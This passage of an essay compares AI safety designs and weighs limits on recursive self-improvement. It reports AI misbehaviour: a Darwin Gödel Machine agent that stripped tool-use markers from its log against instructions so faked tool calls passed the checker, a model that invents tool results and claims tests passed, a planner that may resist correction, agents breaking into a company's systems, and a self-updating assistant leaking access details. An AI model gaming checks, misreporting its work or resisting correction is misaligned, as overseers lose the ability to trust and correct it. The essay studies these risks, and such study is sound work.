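They acknowledge other gaps. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, malicious inputs, or interactions among several such systems. It also measures safety against the best conclusion the data allow, so it misses any hazard the data don't reveal. The paper lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. Developing one may be the hardest engineering in the proposal, because most of what people write mixes facts and claims.

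In April 2026, Bengio told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, about LawZero's two lines of experiment. One trains small models from scratch with the new objective and compares them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. The other adjusts existing open-weight models, which gives up the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves without a collapse in ability. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November.

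### Too late, or an agent after all

Scientist AI may arrive too late, partly for lack of money. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview, and a frontier model would need billions. Wiblin also doubts Bengio's suggestion that an honest predictor might outperform current models, because if it could, companies would have every reason to fund it. Bengio replies that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competing companies focus entirely on small changes to existing methods.

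He also points out that Scientist AI can use transformers, the usual training algorithms and much of the same data as today's models, and that a guardrail would be useful long before a complete replacement for those models. This is a good answer on cost but only a partial one on timing. A guardrail has to predict the harm an agent's proposed action would cause. If the agent finds a kind of cyberattack that the predictor cannot recognise, even an honest predictor will give it a low risk estimate. So a guardrail that is several years behind the agents it checks may miss the actions that matter most.

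The other objection is that people will turn the predictor into an agent. They would need only a short program that lists the possible actions, gets the predictor's estimate of how likely each one is to achieve a goal safely, and carries out the one with the best score. Bengio agrees that this works, and told Wiblin that an agentic Scientist AI is the next step after the guardrail. He believes that similar mathematics can make it safe. In July, however, LawZero still described agentic extensions as current research, and the published theorem does not cover them.

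Choosing actions this way requires a more accurate predictor than checking them does. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in a thousand as safe. An agent that proposes a single harmful action has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it through. A program that searches through 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten that pass, and if harmful shortcuts tend to achieve the goal faster, it will pick one of the ten. This can happen even if the predictor has no hidden goal, because the search itself selects actions that the predictor has misjudged. Bengio expects that having the same model propose and check actions will help, because the proposer has not been trained to get past the checker, but the two then also share their mistakes.

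The plan for an agentic version shows how Bengio's position has narrowed. In 2025 he saw the danger as agency combined with superhuman ability. In the 2026 paper, the root of the problem is *implicit* agency, meaning goals that nobody specified and that may not show in a system's answers. Any goals the wider system needs would be written in code that people can read. This position is easier to defend than a world without agents, but it loses some of the simplicity that made the original proposal attractive.

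### LeCun: a planner with written objectives

LeCun does not object to agents. The design he set out in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is an agent from the start. Its perception module summarizes the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state that would follow each one. A cost module scores the predicted states, giving better ones lower scores. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the total score and repeats this until it finds a good plan. The system carries out the first step or two, observes the result and plans again.

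The world model learns mostly by observation. LeCun wants it to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and to skip unpredictable detail, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The cost module has two parts. The designers fix the first, which holds the basic objectives, and LeCun insists that learning must never change it, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The second, the critic, learns to estimate the costs that the first part will assign after the plan ends. In later talks he has described the task objective and the safety constraints, or guardrails, as separate terms that every plan must satisfy.

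The planning works on a small scale. In 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta described V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, the model searched for actions whose predicted result was close to the picture. It used this method to direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no training data from. The experiment tested planning on simple physical tasks, not whether safety constraints hold when the planner is very capable.

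LeCun says that language models are too limited to be dangerous and that his own design would be easier to control. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often treat them as one.

One of LeCun's well-known arguments for the limits of language models is that their errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong with each word-piece it produces, and can never recover, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.001, an answer of 1,000 pieces is correct only 37 per cent of the time. But models can recover from mistakes, because they can run their code, read the error message and try again. LeCun may still be right that language models will never understand the physical world as people do. But an attacker doesn't need that understanding, only skill with computers, which these models have. It is hard to maintain that they are harmless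 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

LeCun's design has an advantage over language models in control. Developers teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples, and a request unlike any of the examples may get through. In LeCun's design, the cost module scores every plan during planning, however unusual the request. Designers can also add a new constraint to the cost without retraining the world model. This advantage matters more if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, because his planners would then be the first AI systems powerful enough to need strict control.

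### A wrong objective stays wrong

The planner can avoid only the harms that are included in its cost function. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee is charged one point for each second it takes, and nothing else. The short route takes 20 seconds and carries a 2 per cent risk of scalding a child, while the long route takes 50 seconds and carries no risk. The robot will choose the short route, because the risk to the child adds no points.

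| Cost of a scald | Risk that the world model predicts | Cost of the short route | Cost of the long route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 2% | 20 | 50 | Short |
| 1,000 | 2% | 40 | 50 | Short |
| 10,000 | 2% | 220 | 50 | Long |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (too low) | 40 | 50 | Short |

So besides remembering the child, the designers have to give the harm enough weight, and the world model has to predict the risk correctly. A hard rule against any plan that might scald someone would remove the need to choose a weight, but it would still rely on the prediction. A robot that accepted no risk at all might also never leave the kitchen.

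LeCun answers that engineers will find such mistakes and add terms to correct them, which he has compared to the way societies write laws. Bengio and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because people who want to evade a law work hard to satisfy its letter while defeating its purpose, and a strong planner searches for loopholes in much the same way, though without ill will. LeCun's answer is surely right for a coffee robot, since somebody will notice the first accident and fix the cost function. It is weaker for a system whose first serious mistake is irreversible, or for one whose world model includes its designers. The latter could predict that they are about to change its objective, and that change may count as a cost to avoid under the present objective. LeCun could add a term for accepting correction, but the safety of the whole system would then depend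 on getting that term right.

His 2022 paper also includes a shortcut that weakens the control he wants. Because planning is slow, the system can train a quick policy to imitate the planner's choices and then act without planning, as a practised driver does. This policy doesn't compare the predicted costs of different actions, so in an unfamiliar situation it could fail in the same way as a language model that has learned refusals from examples.

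### Where the designs conflict

All three researchers deny that great intelligence must come with goals of its own. Each would put knowledge of the world in one component and decisions about what to do in another, where people can inspect and change them. None of their proposals requires a ban on AI improving AI. Drexler expects it to happen, and Bengio and colleagues list designing more capable AI as a use of Scientist AI, though Bengio pleads with companies not to let *untrusted* systems do that work.

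Drexler, Bengio and LeCun would still handle the same job differently. If a company wanted AI to run a year of experiments on battery materials, Drexler would have separate services suggest materials, simulate them, schedule the laboratory and analyse the results, with no service responsible for the whole year. Bengio's original Scientist AI would estimate what each experiment might reveal and what harm it might do, and leave the choice to people. LeCun would give one planner the objective and the constraints and let it plan the full year.

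LeCun's planner is an agent by Bengio's definition, because it can act, has a goal, and is as intelligent as its builders can make it. Drexler would worry less about the goal itself than about its scope and duration, because a planner with a year to work and a laboratory to run has far more use for extra resources than a service that finishes in an hour.

Bengio's planned agent brings him closer to LeCun. Both would use a model of the world to compare possible actions against objectives that people have written down. They still disagree, mainly about training. LeCun's critic learns from the costs that follow the system's own actions, and his quick policy learns from the plans that scored best. Bengio forbids training the predictor on the consequences of its outputs, because he thinks that is how a system acquires goals nobody wrote.

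## The case that restricting self-improvement would itself be a failure

People who oppose limits on AI improving AI often predict that rivals will ignore them, but some think a limit would be a failure even if everyone obeyed it and it worked exactly as intended. The AI that speeds up work on the next model can also help people test that model, cure diseases and look for safer designs. A limit would sacrifice some of these benefits, and these opponents think the loss would be too great.

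### Safety work uses the same tools

Dean Ball makes this case in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay on his site Hyperdimensional. He was responding to people who said that new evidence of AI speeding up Anthropic's research made them feel physically ill. Ball takes their worldview seriously because people who hold it have been right about a lot. But he fears they will repeat the mistake of the climate movement, which he says began by opposing carbon emissions and ended up treating energy use itself as a sickness. The equivalent mistake would be to condemn all use of AI to improve AI, when nearly all of it so far is weak recursion.

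Ball points out that every frontier AI company relies on increasingly capable AI for safety. The companies use it to monitor agents for misbehaviour, strengthen their cybersecurity and help with research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He thinks making AI safe would be far harder without this help, and perhaps impossible. He also concedes that research in these fields can make models more capable. A rule that allowed AI help with safety but banned it for capability would therefore soon become hard to apply, because many projects do both.

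Jeff Clune makes a similar argument in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He is a computer scientist who recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, so he has an obvious stake. He and his colleagues have used open-ended search, which keeps generating new variations without a fixed end point, to find weaknesses in AI models. One of their methods, Rainbow Teaming, produces many different prompts that might make a model misbehave, and developers can then patch the weaknesses it exposes. Clune has also co-written warnings that open-ended search is itself risky because its results surprise people. He also does this work because he thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, but that reason no longer holds if a restriction works.

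In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind say they think automated research could make progress too fast for people to keep up, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work. This is a weak argument against restricting self-improvement, because a restriction that worked would also prevent the acceleration. Their other reason holds up better. They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at the human level, and people will struggle to supervise a system more capable than themselves even if it arrives slowly. They therefore plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

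### What the automated researchers did

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents far outperformed two people on a single research problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported on ten problems, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

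For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then used the score to choose its next attempt.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a method does badly on any one benchmark. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has a geometric mean of zero, though its ordinary average is 60 per cent. On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents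 never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on the task. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of search on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the people 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

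Chen, Wen and Kirchner rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing the result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, one for each method, so it is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. First attempts at this task evidently tend to fail, so having only one attempt put the people at a disadvantage. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

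The agents' repairs may have had side effects. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Deployment might reveal problems that the audit missed, but a ban on all such work would give up something useful.

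### Help without handing over control

A ban on strong recursion alone would have allowed every one of these experiments. They were weak recursion, because people chose the failures, decided which benchmarks counted and could have rejected any result. Ball accepts a ban on strong recursion, and he would also require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators to their development teams, disclose worrying incidents even when nobody was harmed, and submit to audits. His argument therefore counts against a broad ban but not against the ban on fully autonomous self-improvement that Bengio has called for.

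Waiting periods would slow safety research fairly little. During the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei recommends, a company could keep using its previous model. Even if the wait applied to safety work, the company would lose only the newest model's advantage over the previous one, for three months at most. Sonnet 5's work on a more capable model suggests that the previous model could still help a great deal.

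Someone still has to decide where directed help ends. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. The August experiments show why the answer may change. In 30 new runs that started from a human idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. A company that sees such results has little reason to keep paying people to choose research directions, and it may then find other decisions that people no longer improve. No single handover looks like the start of strong recursion. People might eventually control only the benchmark, and Conitzer doubts that they would know what to put in it.

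### The price of waiting

Clune does his work mainly because superintelligence might end suffering from diseases such as childhood leukaemia and Alzheimer's. Ball expects a revolution in medicine soon and thinks better synthetic biology is essential to it. He also thinks the benefits are hard to separate from the dangers, since the skill in chemistry that could help design a weapon could also produce new materials. He adds that when a model finds a flaw in software, the flaw was already there, and a hostile state may have known about it. But a flaw known to one intelligence agency usually does less damage than one that thousands of people can find.

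Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate the price of waiting. Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work helped make AI risk a field of study. He observes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching now beats never launching whenever

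(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people who want a restriction propose waiting forever, so Bostrom also lets safety research reduce the danger over time. The best time to wait is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it (0.223 if the risk falls by 20 per cent a year). The present death rate, m₀, is 0.025 a year, and m₁, the rate after a successful launch, is about 0.0007. A negative answer means that waiting does not pay. The formula gives these waits:

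| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 7.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 10.2 years | 2.0 years |

When safety research barely reduces the risk, waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. When safety research is very fast, people don't need to wait long.

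In the model, launching can be the best choice even when it is very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best time to launch is after 7.3 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 10 per cent. Waiting another year would cut that chance by only two percentage points, while the average person would have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from something else in the meantime. This makes sense if only people alive today count, but it looks reckless if people who might live later count too, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a year's delay would barely affect them. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

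Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper. He notes at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors affect which timeline is best, and in the paper he declines to endorse any particular policy. Even under the model's own assumptions, a delay is often best. The six waits of up to 90 days in Häggström's calculation total at most a year and a half, which is shorter than most of the waits in the table. A delay also leads to deaths only to the extent that treatments would otherwise have reached patients sooner, and Bostrom himself notes that new medicines need long clinical trials.

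Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. He would move quickly to that stage and then pause for a few months or years. This weighs against limiting AI-assisted research now, since a limit would delay that stage, and an extra year before it may add less safety than an extra year after it. But his pause only works if the system stays unchanged while people study it. If an AI is already directing the development of its successor, the model may be obsolete before researchers finish studying it. A ban on strong recursion would therefore help make Bostrom's pause possible.

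### When a delay does not end

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In that scenario, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. So a permanent ban on self-improvement could be a catastrophe in his sense even if it never killed anyone directly.

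In his 2026 paper, Bostrom describes how a short ban might become permanent. He compares this to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water, because people might postpone the launch each time its date arrives. They could do this without being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group can have good reasons to wait a few more decades.

When a leading company uses its lead to pause for extra precautions, the pause ends once competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

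However, a limit on self-improvement is unlikely to cause permanent stagnation. It would stop AI from directing AI development, but people could carry on, as they did for decades before AI could help much. Stagnation would follow only if people could never reach technological maturity while they remained in charge, or if the limit grew into a ban on AI progress. Ball's comparison with the climate movement makes the second a reasonable political worry. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving the limit an expiry date or stating in advance what evidence would lead them to lift it. They could also repeal the limit if it proved to be a mistake, whereas nobody could reverse extinction.

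Even a temporary limit could cause trouble when it ends. Bostrom warns of an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and AI then advances suddenly. If available computing power doubled every year, there would be 16 times as much of it after a four-year limit. People would also have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models. Lifting the limit in stages would help, though it would make the delay longer.

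### Who may continue

A restriction can also increase the power of anyone it exempts. Willison (2026) quotes a thread by Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai. Howard accused Anthropic of choosing the opposite of the safe path by using its top model for frontier AI research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. He proposed that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing and avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

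Howard's proposal would do more to balance power between companies than to slow the frontier. The second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then be the new leader and have to stop, but the old leader could use the new model to overtake it, so the frontier would keep moving. Howard probably wouldn't mind, because he wants to open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible and doesn't want to slow it at all. He offered the proposal as a test for companies that say they want to slow down.

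The suspicion behind the test is fair. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up, although it finds Anthropic's leaders sincere. Sincere people can still end up with too much power. Exempting the military might be even worse than exempting a company. Bostrom expects a national security exemption to reduce transparency and democratic oversight and make AI-assisted coups more likely.

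These objections apply to exemptions. A rule that applies equally to everyone does not let the leader pull further ahead, and a leader that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. So Anthropic's own waiting period should slightly reduce its lead, if the company keeps to it.

Howard's preferred remedy, opening the process to everyone, also spreads the danger. If each organisation with a powerful self-improving system had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in any year would be about 5 per cent with five organisations and about 87 per cent with two hundred. Real organisations differ in how careful they are, but Howard's remedy includes the careless ones. A company also cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

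A company that runs a model on its own computers can offer wide access and still refuse dangerous requests. But outsiders then have to trust its refusals. Willison had published a post the same day titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". The evaluators and audits that Ball supports could catch a company quietly giving its competitors worse help, without handing the model to everyone.

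### Would a free search find a safer design?

Another objection to restrictions is that they might keep a dangerous architecture in use. If the danger lies in the kind of system that companies now build, people need to find a better kind, and AI could speed up the search. Restrictions could hurt small groups such as LawZero most, because they cannot hire thousands of engineers but could afford agents at $4 an hour.

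This assumes that the search would select for safety, but a search selects for whatever its evaluator rewards. Suppose a company has AI propose new designs, some of them agents and others pure predictors that never act, and keeps the design that completes the most office work without help. The company will keep an agent, however safe the predictors are.

Jonathan Zittrain's Harvard Gazette interview gives an idea of what might count as progress in such a search. He reports that some people expect today's AI to prototype systems quite unlike itself. His example of a real improvement is working out how to connect models more closely to the world, so that they can act in it, evaluate how they did and adapt. The resulting system would have a new design, but it would also be more of an agent, which is the direction that worries Bengio.

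A search that isn't scored on safety can produce less safe results as it gets better at the task. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

The August experiments show that AI can also search for ways to make AI safer when people reward it for doing so. But the agents mostly stayed close to what they had read. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed the same published approach, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of training techniques. Turing Post describes a similar weakness in agents that train other models, which get stuck making small adjustments and rarely check whether the whole approach is wrong. Extra computing power helped these agents on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest.

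Chen, Wen and Kirchner were able to steer their agents away from familiar methods by accepting only those that an AI judge rated as novel. The new methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. But all of these were new ways to train an existing network, and finding a replacement for today's agents would be a much larger job.

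Safety also takes longer to measure. A half-hour experiment can be run 48 times a day, but a test for a failure that only appears after an agent has worked for three weeks can be run only about 17 times a year. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability for this reason. A faster search would then favour improvements that are quick to test, and a new architecture whose main advantage is honesty over many years would be among the slowest to test.

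Rapid progress can also lock in the present design. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some safety approaches might in theory offer more robust guarantees but may not be ready in time. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers can easily add to current training methods, which they would have less reason to do if they had more time. A limit that slowed the leading agents but left LawZero free to use AI in its research would give a safer design a better chance of catching up than no limit.

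## Whether a system keeps its design while it is being improved

Companies would use AI to improve a safer design too, so finding one would not end the dispute. If the design's safe features survive hundreds of rounds of changes, people can deal with most of the danger by choosing the right architecture at the start. The inherited-error calculation assumed a chance of loss in each generation. In a real system, that chance depends on which parts can change and who or what judges the changes.

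### No change without a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the strictest rule for self-modification. It describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, named the program after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose formulas refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs. The designers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever they know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life, T:

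u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current software. When it finds both, the machine switches. This test is demanding because keeping the current software includes the option of searching longer and finding something better.

The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. It can also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Its goals last because each version has to meet the previous version's standard.

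The rule protects the utility function but not any other limit the designers intended. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years spends ten years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. If reward grows in proportion to computing speed, this increases the total reward when the new hardware is more than about 11 per cent faster, since 90 years at 1.11 times the old speed gives about as much reward as 100 years at the old speed. Designers who wanted the machine to stay on its original computer would have to include that requirement in the utility function.

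A Gödel machine also cannot make a change unless it can prove that the change is an improvement, which in practice rules out nearly all improvements. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and hinder another, and there are no known axioms from which to prove which will happen.

### A part that the system cannot rewrite

Ten years later, Schmidhuber contributed to a design that relies on observation. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts with a small "seed" of human-written code and builds the rest from experience. It continually adds components and drops those that perform poorly. The prototype learned to hold real-time conversations with people, using more than speech, by watching others do it.

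The system needs only evidence of good performance to change most of its parts, but it can never rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it might then escape the constraints its designers imposed. The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but it needs a proof first.

A part that a system cannot change can still lose its effect. Suppose a robot has a fixed rule against entering a room while a person is in it. The robot cannot change the rule, but it can change the model it uses to recognise people. If the new model misses a child behind a sofa, the rule will not stop the robot from entering, because the model has detected nobody in the room.

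Correcting such a mistake while the system runs could be difficult. Nivel and colleagues intend it to work for long periods without its designers. An operator cannot control its behaviour directly and can only give instructions, which the system weighs against what it has learned.

### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built and tested a design that uses a benchmark in place of the proof. One of the senior authors, Jeff Clune, defends work on self-improving AI. The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that calls a language model and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

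In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it still runs and can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

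After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to try a problem several times and pick the best answer. When the original agent made all the changes and was never itself improved, progress soon tapered off.

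The improvements also held with a different language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the original agent solved 19 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues kept the model's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive fixed. They ran everything in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour. The experiment is only weak evidence that a design can survive improvement, because the agents could rewrite the program around the model but not the model itself.

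The archive has mixed implications for safety. The line of agents leading to the winner included two that scored lower than their parents, so a rule rejecting every such agent would have blocked the best result. An agent that had lost a safety feature could also enter the archive, since agents only had to run and edit code to get in. But the archive also records every change, so it is possible to return to an earlier agent.

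### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to produce agents that prevented a safety problem. The language model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and imaginary results as plain text, then reported that all the tests had passed.

The agents' software added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by keeping better records of tool use and removing false claims from the output. Another scored 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. Without the markers, the checker could no longer detect imitated tool calls, and the model could go on inventing them.

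The checker never changed. The researchers had hidden its code from the agents, because this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code. But the checker relied on markers that the agents could remove. So the system must not be able to alter the evidence a checker uses, as well as the checker itself.

People could find this problem in a short edit to the code, but that becomes much harder with thousands of long edits.

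### Later systems leave less fixed

The 2025 paper described the fixed search rules as a possible obstacle to faster progress. Later systems have changed how the search works or made more of it editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a parent by the performance of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Dream-RSI, a 2026 system covered in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), improves its exploration strategy by replaying past discoveries but does not change the coding agent.

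In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a handwritten procedure specified what kind of improvement each agent should look for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single program, called a hyperagent, that contains both the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements, and can edit both. It can therefore get better at improving itself as well as at the task.

The researchers tested the hyperagents on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372. When the part that made improvements could not change, the scores were 0 and 0.213. But the older system scored 0.590 and 0.348 after people adapted its fixed procedure to the two tasks by hand. With five runs of each version, the difference between the hyperagents and this adapted system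 was not statistically significant.

So keeping the procedure fixed did not clearly reduce performance by much, as long as engineers adapted it to each new task. But companies want to automate that work, which may be reason enough for them to let the system change the procedure. The hyperagents' methods also transferred to a third task, grading mathematics solutions, without anyone having to adapt them.

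| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | What decides whether a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including its goals | The hardware's basic rules; everything else is open to a proof | A proof of higher utility by the current standard |
| Nivel and colleagues' design | Most of its components | The management of motivations | How well the component performs |
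| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's program | The language model, the benchmark, the search rules and the procedure for suggesting improvements | The agent must run and edit code; a higher score makes it a likelier parent |
| Hyperagents | The agent's program and its way of making improvements | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | Test scores |

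None of the three systems that researchers have built shows what happens when an AI rewrites everything, because people protected the most important standards in all of them.

### Useful changes that cause harm later

Even limited changes can make a system less safe. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies personal assistants that update their own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The language models' weights do not change, and nobody tries to corrupt the assistants.

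Each assistant first does a series of ordinary tasks and can update itself as it works. The researchers then switch off the updates and give it new tasks that test its safety. A twin that never updated itself takes the same tests. In one example, feedback on an early task led an assistant to adopt a rule that was useful there. It later applied the rule in the wrong setting and disclosed access information that the recipient did not need. Its twin kept the information private.

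Across three language models and three kinds of update, the assistants that updated themselves completed more of the later tasks than their twins in all but one case, but they had safety failures in every case. However, the researchers searched for these failures, rewriting tasks until the updated assistant failed and its twin did not. The results therefore show that ordinary feedback can damage safety, but not how often it does, which is the figure the inherited-error calculation needs.

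Changes to the model itself can have a similar effect. According to *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Attempts in the same study to repair agents that relied too heavily on past experience did not fully restore their safety.

These experiments are good evidence that learned habits of caution can erode, but weaker evidence about limits that engineers build outside the model. An assistant that has lost its caution about access codes still cannot send them if separate software blocks the message.

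### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks those outside limits will erode as well. His 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about the proposal to build only tools, which give people information and leave every action to them. (The title is a figure of speech. Gwern's argument concerns economic and learning pressures, and it does not require a tool to want anything.)

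The economic pressure comes from the time people take and the money they cost. A trading firm whose AI waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to a firm whose AI trades by itself. Companies will therefore give their tools the power to act, even if nobody set out to build an agent.

The pressure from learning is less obvious. Gwern argues that agents will also be better at understanding the world, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to look at, which calculations to run and what data to collect. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it chooses the temperature for each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and find the answer to within a degree in ten tests. If the temperatures are random, it will need about 2,000 tests to narrow the gap around the answer to one degree on average.

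If Gwern is right, a company that wants the most intelligent tool has a reason to make it more like an agent. That would threaten the comprehensive AI services that Drexler favours and Scientist AI, whose safety depends on keeping agency out of the predictor.

Companies' enthusiasm for agents supports the economic part of the argument. But the temperature example also shows a weakness in the part about learning. A few lines of ordinary code can choose the next temperature, and no one would consider that program dangerous. Choosing data well requires some freedom, but not broad goals or much power.

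### Drexler's separation of choice and authority

Drexler wants to limit the authority of his services, so he can accept that they will make many choices. A service that selects experiments might have a fixed budget and a list of permitted tests, neither of which it can change. Better algorithms would improve its choices without increasing its budget. Reinforcement learning need not change this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler points out that a reward is a signal that guides training, and the trained system does not have to seek rewards once it is in use.

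This is a good answer to the argument about learning, because a model can become less careful as it is improved and still be unable to spend money that the payment system refuses to release. Engineers have to keep the agent from editing the software that enforces the limit, as the case of the agent that removed the markers from its log shows.

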